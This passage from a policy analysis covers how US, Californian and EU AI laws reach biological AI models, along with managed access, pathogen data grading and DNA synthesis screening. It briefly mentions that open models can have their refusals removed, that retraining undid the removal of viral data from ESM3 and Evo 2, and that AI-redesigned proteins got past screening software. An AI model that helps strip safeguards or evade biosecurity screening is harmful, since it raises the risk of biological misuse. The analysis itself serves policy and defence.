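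But which companies the rule covers would depend heavily on how its trigger is worded. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording probably leaves out spending purely on protein design. It might still cover Isomorphic Labs through Alphabet, if the law treats connected firms as one, but it would probably not cover a drug company with its own models and no general-purpose AI. A rule meant to cover capable models in the drug industry would also have to count spending on biological AI.

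The same shift makes the field harder for outsiders to survey. Both inventories depend heavily on published papers, and Epoch AI says it has limited insight into models that biotechnology and drug companies build for their own use. As the best tools move into private hands, surveys like these will increasingly miss them, whether or not they have safeguards, and the published share of models with safeguards could stay the same. Teran argues that limited access may prevent some misuse but also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the models can do. This loss of information strengthens the case for a legal duty to report, whichever trigger the law uses.

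It is too early to say how far the shift toward private work will go. Teran's account rests on interviews and examples and gives no figures for the share of work that has become private. She also describes an open ecosystem that is still active. The OpenFold consortium released all its training data, and in December 2025 the University of Washington published RFdiffusion3, which is about ten times faster than its predecessor. Existing open tools will stay available whatever the companies do next, so a rule for large firms would at best cover only new capabilities.

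### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The assumption that development is concentrated looks much safer for general-purpose models, at least for the most capable ones. The question is how long the leaders stay ahead. *BioTIER* (2026), which tests how well models refuse dangerous biological requests, cites a May 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed models by about four months. The estimate uses Epoch AI's general index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

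Suppose a leading company's model reaches a worrying level of ability on 1 January. The company hosts the model, filters requests and bans suspicious users. If the estimated lag of about four months holds for that ability, anyone will be able to download a comparable model by about 1 May and run it without those controls. A rule that binds only the company with the closed model would therefore delay uncontrolled access by about four months. In its framework, Anthropic asks for a risk report every six months and a review of the law's criteria at least once a year. Both intervals are longer than the lag.

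Four months of warning is still useful. Tests on the leading models would give officials an idea of what downloadable models will soon be able to do, and DNA sellers could use the time to improve their checks. But four months is very little time to pass a law or set up an agency, so those would have to exist already.

The estimate compares open models with closed ones, not small firms with large ones. Some open models come from very large companies, and a developer-based rule could require those companies to test a model before they publish its weights. Such a rule would miss only capable open models from developers that are too small to trigger it or outside the country's jurisdiction, which is a narrower gap than the headline figure suggests. Teran reports that Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, may be moving from open models to closed ones. If other developers followed, the lag could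 grow without any new law.

More seriously, a general index does not measure biological capability, because it mixes in subjects such as mathematics and coding. An open model that is four months behind overall could be level in virology or a year behind, depending partly on its training data. SecureBio has built a Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same statistical method as Epoch AI's index but with tests relevant to biosecurity. A lag measured on that index would be a much better guide for lawmakers.

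Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because scores for raw ability don't account for safeguards. Someone whom a leading model refuses to help may get more from a weaker model that answers everything, and for that person the lag is already zero or negative. The relevant comparison is between what the closed model will provide with its filters on and what the open model can do with its refusals removed.

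## Which models and developers the laws cover

Most of the biological models in these surveys came from universities and took little computing power to train. Since 2023, however, lawmakers in the United States and Europe have mostly written rules for very large training runs by very large companies. Of their main measures, only an American executive order that is no longer in force had a separate threshold for biology.

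### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most capable models to report safety information to the federal government. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Neither threshold depended on how much the developer earned.

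The order kept compute as its trigger but set a separate threshold for biological models. This is probably the simplest way to bring them into a general AI law, since it adds only one figure and requires no new method of measurement. The threshold still missed capable tools that need very little compute, such as RFdiffusion. NTI, writing while the order was in force, wanted regulators to consider the amount and kind of training data as well. It also complained that official guidance lacked steps to take after identifying a risky model.

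President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the biological threshold lasted about 15 months. The Mint opinion article *The federal government is becoming an agent of AI chaos* cites the revocation to argue that executive orders make poor regulation because a new administration can reverse them overnight. California's law, the EU's law and the main bill in Congress have no comparable threshold for biology.

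### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning by the developer (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

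Anyone who trains a frontier model has to publish basic information about it. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue from any business counts, so a big drug company would be a large developer if it trained a frontier model. A laboratory funded by billions of dollars from investors might not be, because investment doesn't count as revenue.

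The phrase "generality of output" may exclude biological models. A protein model can serve many purposes, from designing enzymes to predicting the effects of mutations, but all its output describes proteins. A court could consider that too narrow, or it could accept generality within biology as enough. The question has no practical effect for now, because training the largest version of ESM3 took only about a hundredth of the 10^26 operations required by the compute test. If a biological model ever reaches that threshold, the phrase could determine whether the law applies. A language model specialised for biology, such as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, is much less likely to raise the problem, since it still answers in ordinary language.

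People who adapt other developers' models are also outside the law in most cases. To be a frontier developer, a person must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A group that downloads a frontier model and retrains it on virus data with little compute does not meet this definition. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that because regulators rely on developers' own compute figures, they cannot check whether someone has got round a threshold by fine-tuning or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

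Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed a provision letting the Attorney General make certain adjustments by regulation. In the law's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed.

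California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions, though only the Legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Thresholds based on compute or revenue meet these criteria better than thresholds based on tested capability. A trigger based on sensitive data would do well on the first criterion but less well on verification.

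New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois legislature passed SB 315 shortly before June 2026. That month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and another member of Congress published a federal proposal on the same subject. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill that followed, from Trahan's office, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety. A small biological model from a university is therefore unlikely to fall under any of the three.

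### The EU AI Act and the language of proteins

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models based on features of the model and sets no minimum company size. Its duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep documentation and share information. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

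The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that releasing a model under a free and open-source licence may exempt a provider from some of the Act's basic obligations, but not from those for systemic risk. A small company that releases a powerful open-weight model therefore has duties in the EU that it would not have in California. *Beyond Training* cites an analysis by Kontosis, who finds that the Act puts duties on the original developer but leaves responsibility for harm after deployment largely unresolved.

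The main obstacle to covering biology models is that the Act can treat a model as a systemic risk only if it counts as general-purpose. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act does not define either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) offer a rough test, under which a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video.

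The American order applied the 10^23 figure to biological models, whereas the EU guidelines combine the same figure with a language requirement that seems to exclude them. NTI had earlier assumed that EU disclosure rules for generative AI would include biological design tools.

Whether the laws cover biological models depends partly on whether a protein sequence counts as language. ESM3, the usual test case, represents a protein by its amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and function. A user supplies part of this information and the model fills in the rest, much as a language model completes a sentence.

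Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that ESM3's largest version already passes the test because it exceeds 10^23 operations and generates sequences in which the order of the units carries meaning. The guidelines do not specify human language. Their examples mention "natural language", but the list is not exhaustive. Hopkins also notes that the chip maker Nvidia has described a similar DNA model as using the "language of life", though a company's slogan is poor evidence of what the Commission meant.

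Qureshi and colleagues think the guidelines refer to human language and therefore exclude ESM3, although they want the Act to cover it. Their reading is probably the better one. The Commission explained that it chose language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives such a wide range of abilities. Its examples of models outside the rules include one trained specifically to model physical systems. Even a model that generates speech is outside if it can only do a narrow set of tasks, such as producing song lyrics.

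An exception to the rough test gives Hopkins a stronger argument. A model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it shows significant generality and does a wide range of distinct tasks well. ESM3 can design new proteins, predict structures and suggest what a protein does. One of the Act's introductory recitals, which help courts interpret it, gives the argument some support. It treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, as general, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. But another recital takes its examples of flexible models from text, audio, images and video, which suggests a much broader range of abilities than protein design.

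Hopkins adds that biological models work well together, since one can pass its output to the next, and that the combination may do far more than either alone. The risk from combinations is real, but this argument is too broad as a test of generality because developers can connect almost any piece of scientific software to another.

The parties to this dispute may also be talking about different versions of ESM3. The smallest is free to download, while the two larger ones are available only through an interface with safety filters. Qureshi and colleagues attribute about 10^24 training operations to the smallest version, but Hopkins gives that figure for the largest, which is far more plausible. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token, or unit of training data. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens for the smallest version,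 which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, a fifteenth of the EU threshold. If the Commission decided that proteins are a language, its test would therefore cover the largest version, which the company already controls, but probably not the downloadable one.

Even then, the largest ESM3 would have only the basic duties, because 10^24 is below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can classify a smaller general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The criteria, in Annex XIII, mention biological sequences as a type of input or output. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislators had biological risks in mind. The inference is fair, though the entry would also make sense for a language model that can read DNA.

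Qureshi and colleagues describe four ways to close the gap:

- the Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 itself as a systemic risk;
- it could rewrite the guidelines, either dropping the language requirement or recognising generality within a specialised field;
- legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be a systemic risk without being general-purpose;
- the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods or the proposed Biotech Act.

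Designation is the quickest option, but it deals with one model at a time. Hopkins would prefer general guidance, so that developers know in advance whether their models are covered. The Commission could issue that guidance on its own, because its guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An amendment would be more secure but slow, and export controls would not address misuse inside the EU.

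None of the options that work through the Act would cover every model, because the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. According to Hopkins, the exemption does not cover ESM3's largest version, which is a commercial product, but it could apply to many university models. Since universities produce most biological models, a broader definition of "language" might change less than either side of the dispute expects.

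### The FRONTIER Act

The June 2026 proposal was a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California. In July they and four colleagues introduced its rules for the most capable models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July, and it has not become law.

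U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes its definition of a foundation model from California, including "generality of output", and sets the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Any company or other organisation that trains such a model is a frontier developer. The bill then adds two higher tiers, which depend on the developer's revenue and AI spending, together with its affiliates', over the previous 36 months:

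| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer must meet both tests to enter a tier, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. Developers would check their tier on the first day of every month. Only very large developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety work continuously.

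Some companies would be large developers under only one of the federal and Californian tests. For example, a hypothetical company that has trained a frontier model, earns $20 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI ($1.2 billion over three years) would be a large developer under the federal bill but not in California. Another frontier developer that earns $600 million a year and spends $200 million a year on AI ($600 million over three years) is large in California but would not be under the bill. The federal test is better at covering heavily funded laboratories with few customers, which was one of the attractions of the spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

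The bill also counts spending more broadly than they did. Its definition includes money for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating any kind of AI, so a company's work on protein models would count towards the total. But the total only matters once the company has trained a frontier model. A drug company could spend $5 billion on biological AI and have no duties under the bill if none of its models was both general-purpose and trained with more than 10^26 operations.

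The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The bill would direct this official to set each threshold so that it covers all models and developers that present catastrophic risk and no others. That instruction would sometimes conflict with the ban on lowering thresholds. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a dangerous ability from 10^26 operations to 10^25, the official would have good reason to lower the compute threshold, but only Congress could do it.

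The one-way power has some justification, because it assures small developers that an agency cannot extend the law to them, and because a fixed threshold already covers more models each year as training runs grow. For biological risk, though, the restriction is a serious drawback, because a dangerous model remains dangerous after it falls behind the frontier.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also limits what developers have to look for. It covers a model that materially contributes, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. For biological weapons, the model must provide "assistance that is not publicly available", whereas California's law refers to "expert-level assistance". A model that explained published methods to a novice might meet California's wording but not the federal bill's, although both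 exclude information available elsewhere in much the same form. Both also exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. An agent that chose and ran a protein-design tool would probably have contributed, but the tool's developer would have no duties whether or not it had.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Unless it provided otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, which addresses distillation more directly than the thresholds do. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them.

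That power would apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. It would not clearly bind an outsider who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone, and it could not be used against a biological model that was never a frontier model.

### Which state laws the bill would override

Pre-emption has caused more argument in Congress than the thresholds have. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the Electronic Privacy Information Center's argument that a president cannot cancel state laws by order. Congress can override state laws by statute, so the wording of the FRONTIER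 Act matters legally.

The June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models for three years, unless Congress renewed the ban. As Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports, Trahan's office expected it to affect a California law on publishing summaries of training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. The July bill is narrower in subject, but its pre-emption section has no expiry date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, all connected with catastrophic risk:

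- what developers disclose about risks, tests and models;
- outside audits and verification;
- reports of safety incidents.

Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause is aimed at, though the word "new" might seem to protect SB 53, which already exists. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and businesses that use AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchases of AI. A state law requiring DNA sellers to screen orders should also survive, because it does not target AI developers.

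The legal status of state rules for biological models is much less certain. For this purpose, the bill defines an AI developer as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model. This would include a university with a small protein model, even though the bill's own duties would never apply to it. If a state required every developer of biological models to disclose any use of sensitive virus data, it would be requiring information about a model's training to reduce a catastrophic risk, which is one of the areas closed to the states.

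Another definition in the same bill supports the opposite result, because it limits catastrophic risks to those that come from a frontier developer's frontier model. Under that definition, the danger from a small protein model is not a catastrophic risk, and the state could keep its law. A court could reasonably accept either argument. If it chose the broader reading of pre-emption, the bill would stop states from filling the gap for biology without filling it at the federal level. Congress could avoid this by adding one sentence that limits pre-emption to frontier developers.

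Rep. Obernolte's office (2026) presents the bill as a way to create a uniform national standard and prevent a patchwork of state rules. Technology companies have long asked for a single standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. Pre-empting laws like SB 53, which concern a handful of companies, would presumably account for a small part of the saving.

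### The November redraft

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a full House vote in December. Then the midterm elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would turn the pre-emption clause into a "floor". The federal rules would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect the public more.

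*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Politico* report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. She had not released the full text by the end of November. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January must be reintroduced.

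A federal floor would probably let California keep the parts of SB 53 that are stricter than the federal law. It could also remove most of the doubt about biology, because a state duty on developers the federal law does not cover is hard to describe as weaker. Much would depend on who decides which law is more protective, since the two would be difficult to rank if a state covered more developers but required less of each. Companies would still have to follow several sets of rules, which was their main complaint.

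By contrast, the White House accord that six large technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary and has no trigger, since it applies only to the companies that signed.

### Four models under each trigger

The table uses invented cases to show the practical differences. The closed general-purpose model belongs to a firm with $20 billion in yearly revenue and $30 billion of AI spending over 36 months. The open-weight one comes from a firm with $100 million in yearly revenue. The university team adapts a small existing model using sensitive virus data, and the total compute, including the original training, is below 10^23 operations.

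The last column shows a hypothetical law with data criteria similar to those biosecurity researchers have proposed. It would apply to anyone who trains or adapts a model on pathogen data that an expert body has graded as sensitive.

| Model | 2023 US order (rescinded) | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | Hypothetical data trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed general-purpose model, 5 × 10^26 operations | Covered | Covered, as a large developer | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | Covered, in the very large tier | Only if the training data included sensitive data |
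| Open-weight general-purpose model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with systemic-risk duties | Not covered | Only if the training data included sensitive data |
| A company's protein model, 10^24 operations | Covered | Not covered | Disputed; systemic-risk duties would need a Commission decision | Not covered | Only if the training data included sensitive data |
| University model adapted with 10^21 operations on sensitive virus data | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered by the compute test; research exemption may also apply | Not covered | Covered |

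All four laws cover the closed model, which is also the easiest to supervise. A law with only a data trigger might not cover it, because a developer could remove the sensitive data and still produce a model that gives novices a great deal of help with biology at a computer, as the leading models did in the 2026 experiment. The evidence of uplift is strongest for this kind of model.

The lack of American coverage for the open-weight model matters more than the model's size suggests, because open models quickly catch up with closed ones. Lowering the American compute threshold to 10^25 would bring the developer into California's basic tier and under the federal bill. The developer would still not face California's heavier duties, which apply only to firms with $500 million in revenue, and it would face the heavier federal duties only if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. The EU covers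 this model because its test does not depend on the developer's finances.

None of the listed laws clearly covers the company's protein model today. Congress could change that by reviving the order's biological threshold, and the EU could revise its guidelines and then designate the model. The gap comes more from how the laws are drafted than from the principle of regulating large developers, since officials can find the company and its training run is large enough for such rules to cover.

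The university's model is harder to cover with a compute threshold. If Epoch AI's cost estimate for larger training runs scales in proportion, 10^21 operations would cost only several thousand dollars. A threshold low enough to include the model would also include a vast number of harmless scientific models. The data trigger avoids this problem because it applies regardless of size, but it depends on graded data and honest reporting. A state could pass such a law now but might not be able to keep it under the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

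## Controls on model access, pathogen data and DNA synthesis

A university group that adapts a small model using sensitive virus data would probably fall outside all the main AI laws. Safeguards specific to biology could still reduce the danger. The group could check who uses its model, whoever holds the virus data could restrict access, and DNA sellers could refuse to make a dangerous design. These controls work the same way regardless of who built the model or how little it cost.

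### Managed access to biological models

Under managed access, people can use a model only after someone has checked who they are and, for riskier models, why they want it. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose this for biology in their NTI paper, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. The checks would depend on how dangerous the tool is and how much of it the user receives. They would be looser for people who use the model through an API, an interface that leaves the model on the host's computers, because the host can still monitor use and withdraw access.

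The framework has four levels of risk:

| Risk level | Example | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes, not yet validated by experiment | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
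| 3, medium | A model that designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | Identified users with a reason to need it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identified users with a specific project that needs it | Identified users with a reason to need it |

A developer might check a user's affiliation by confirming an institutional email address and looking up any institution it does not know. To check that the user has a reason to use the tool, it would also verify their identity by video call or official document, and look for scientific publications or an employer in a relevant field. At the strictest level, it would ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. DNA sellers often go further for their riskiest orders and require signed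 approval from the customer's biosafety officer. This is reasonable because they supply physical material rather than only a design, as a model does.

Checking users has an advantage over filtering their requests because a filter may miss a danger that resembles nothing already known. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, argue that content filters suit biology poorly because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. They propose that research institutions vouch for their own scientists, in a system modelled on banks' checks against money laundering.

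Both proposals are weaker against insiders. Mint reports that investigators traced the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, to a microbiologist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. Someone with that career would pass most checks on affiliation and might well have a plausible project. Monitoring approved users could catch some insiders, but only if they use the model through an API.

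Developers already run such checks. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an interface, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation. GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires registration with an institutional email address. These examples are good evidence that managed access is practical, but not that it prevents misuse. Developers often adopt it for commercial reasons. Carter and Butchello drew on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop, which can identify practical problems but cannot measure how many dangerous users the checks would stop.

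In the case studies, the main problems for small developers are money and staff. One small international organisation has data and a tool from research on DNA screening that could help someone defeat the screening. It expects to spend staff time on every applicant and perhaps to pay lawyers to write data agreements. A small foundation that shares biological datasets found that no single licence suited all its contributors, and it spent considerable time and legal fees working out an alternative. It has not needed formal checks so far because it mostly deals with people it already knows. Staff at US national laboratories, by contrast, were confident they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to manage access even to very large models.

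National laboratories could therefore host models for universities, as Rivera also suggests. But scientists in other countries may not want to depend on an American government platform. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some researchers might refuse to identify themselves for fear that their interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation. Checks on whether users are legitimate also tend to favour people at rich, established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms and want the criteria for legitimacy to be flexible, although flexible criteria are harder to apply consistently.

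A model's risk level can rise when someone validates its designs in a laboratory, but by then its weights may already be public. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, and the experiments that produced working bacteriophages followed in September. The same could happen with a more dangerous model, so developers would have to set the level cautiously before release, when they know least about what the model can do.

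The framework is also voluntary. Fewer than 4% of the models in Epoch AI's count are available only through an interface the developer controls, so most developers would have to change how they publish. Journals and funders often require open release of these tools, which gives developers a reason not to change.

### Grading pathogen data

Controls on data apply earlier, before anyone trains a model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, set out five Biosecurity Data Levels, the grading scheme on which a data trigger could rely. The team includes three authors of the 2024 *Science* article that called for rules on biological models. In general terms, the levels are:

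| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None required |
| 1 | Basic data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave and cross between species | Accreditation of the user's identity |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses dangerous to people | Approval of each use, with secure computing |
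| 4 | Data on altered viruses that are more dangerous than the natural ones | Screening before access, with secure computing |

For data at the top two levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment. They would submit code to run on isolated computers and would never receive a copy of the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them. Scientists could train a model there, but could not take away the weights of one trained on highly hazardous data.

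To protect patients' privacy, OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States already let approved researchers analyse medical records without exporting them. These systems are a good precedent for keeping data secure while scientists use it, but a weaker one for AI, because they were not built for large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that such runs may need special computing clusters or partnerships with large cloud companies. They want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

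The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has committees that decide who may see human genetic data. Their decisions can take months, scientists have complained that some seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. To avoid these problems with pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write objective rules. Scientists would grade their own projects before collecting data, and a committee would review the grade within a guaranteed time. Anyone who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The restrictions would not apply to data on a pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak, because sharing those data quickly can save lives.

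Other researchers have partly undone the removal of viral data from ESM3 and Evo 2 by retraining the models. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as a reason to control the data itself. If outsiders could not get the data needed to retrain a model, its developer could publish the weights with less risk. Academic scientists may therefore find data controls more acceptable than limits on publishing.

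However, the proposal covers only newly created data. Scientists have already published large amounts of virus data, and no government can recall the copies. How much this matters depends on what data future models need. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that the most worrying abilities require data linking a virus's genes to their effects, which is expensive to produce and requires expertise. But they acknowledge that some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, much of the necessary data is already public and the levels would need revision.

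Data held abroad pose a similar problem. A laboratory in a country without these rules could publish a dataset that Americans would have to restrict, and anyone could download it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They argue that no country gains from the spread of dangerous abilities, but a country could still gain scientific prestige or investment by having looser rules. Until other governments adopt them, American controls would mainly delay access to data that American laboratories produce.

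### How sellers screen DNA orders

Synthesis screening applies later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. The seller compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the seller finds a concerning match, it checks the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Companies began screening voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the years after 2002, when the chemical synthesis of poliovirus showed that the technology could be misused.

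In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the screening of DNA orders as largely an honour system. He explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A seller that skips it may win the business, and one careless seller can undermine the work of all the others.

AI also makes the comparison with known threats less reliable. In October 2025, *Science* published a test of sellers' screening software. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software in computer-based tests. Screening companies wrote and distributed fixes before the paper appeared. The study is evidence of a gap in the software, but the researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would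 be dangerous. It is also evidence that sellers can respond quickly when researchers warn them privately. But better design tools may open new gaps, so tests and repairs need continued funding.

The study's own data and tools needed managed access, because they could help someone probe the screening systems. Carter and Butchello report that Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science arranged to share them in tiers, with stricter conditions for the more sensitive parts.

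Recognising a sequence by what it does is the harder problem. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reported that the American standard was due to move towards this kind of screening on 13 October 2026, but that the government had not issued the promised guidance. Without it, two sellers could reasonably reach different decisions on the same order.

### The 2024 framework and its replacement

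That standard came from a framework the White House released in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, scientists who received federal funding for life sciences research had to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from sellers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. Legis1, a political news service, reports that the Congressional Research Service still found no replacement in July 2026.

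The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded scientists will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and screen sequences with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which will also test the suppliers. The 2024 framework had relied on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in a customer's laboratory, must not run any job that verified software has not authorised.

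The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A scientist who breaks the rules could lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to enforce the policy among their own staff.

But the requirement depends on where the buyer's money comes from, so a company funded by private investors can still buy from a seller that checks nothing. NTI points out that sellers with both government-funded and privately funded customers may choose to screen everyone, while those with only privately funded customers have little reason to bear the cost. Bloomfield and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier American rules on biological research, many of which applied only to institutions with government grants.

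Specialists interviewed by *Science* welcomed the policy, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese report on those interviews, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University as calling the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Endy also warned that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and may not get the money for it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange older machines but does not require them to.

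### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

Congress could extend screening to the rest of the market. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741). The bill would apply to anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or equipment for making it, to people in the United States, with no exemption for small sellers and regardless of how the buyer is funded.

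| Feature | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Anyone in the United States |
| Who checks the sellers | NIST verifies software and tests suppliers | The Commerce Department sets up audits and tests at random intervals |
| Records of orders | Kept for at least eight years | No period set |
| Main penalty | Loss of federal funding | Up to $500,000 for an individual or $750,000 for an organisation |
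| How it could end | A later administration could revise it | Congress would have to repeal it |

The Commerce Department would have a year to write the detailed rules and would have to review them at least every two years. It would keep a list of sequences of concern, with a fast procedure for adding new ones. Sellers would have a way to share information about suspicious orders while protecting customers' privacy. To limit the burden on science, the department could exempt plainly harmless products from customer checks and let sellers offer faster reviews to universities with good records.

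Foreign companies would also have to comply with the bill to sell to American customers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening around the world through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. The bill does not cover American companies' sales to customers in other countries, but NTI wants a final law to include them.

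A related bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House. NTI wants the new Congress to combine the two bills and pass the combined bill early in its term. California is considering its own law, Assembly Bill 1864. Gammack credits the state for acting but prefers a national rule, because differing state laws would be difficult to administer and easy to avoid.

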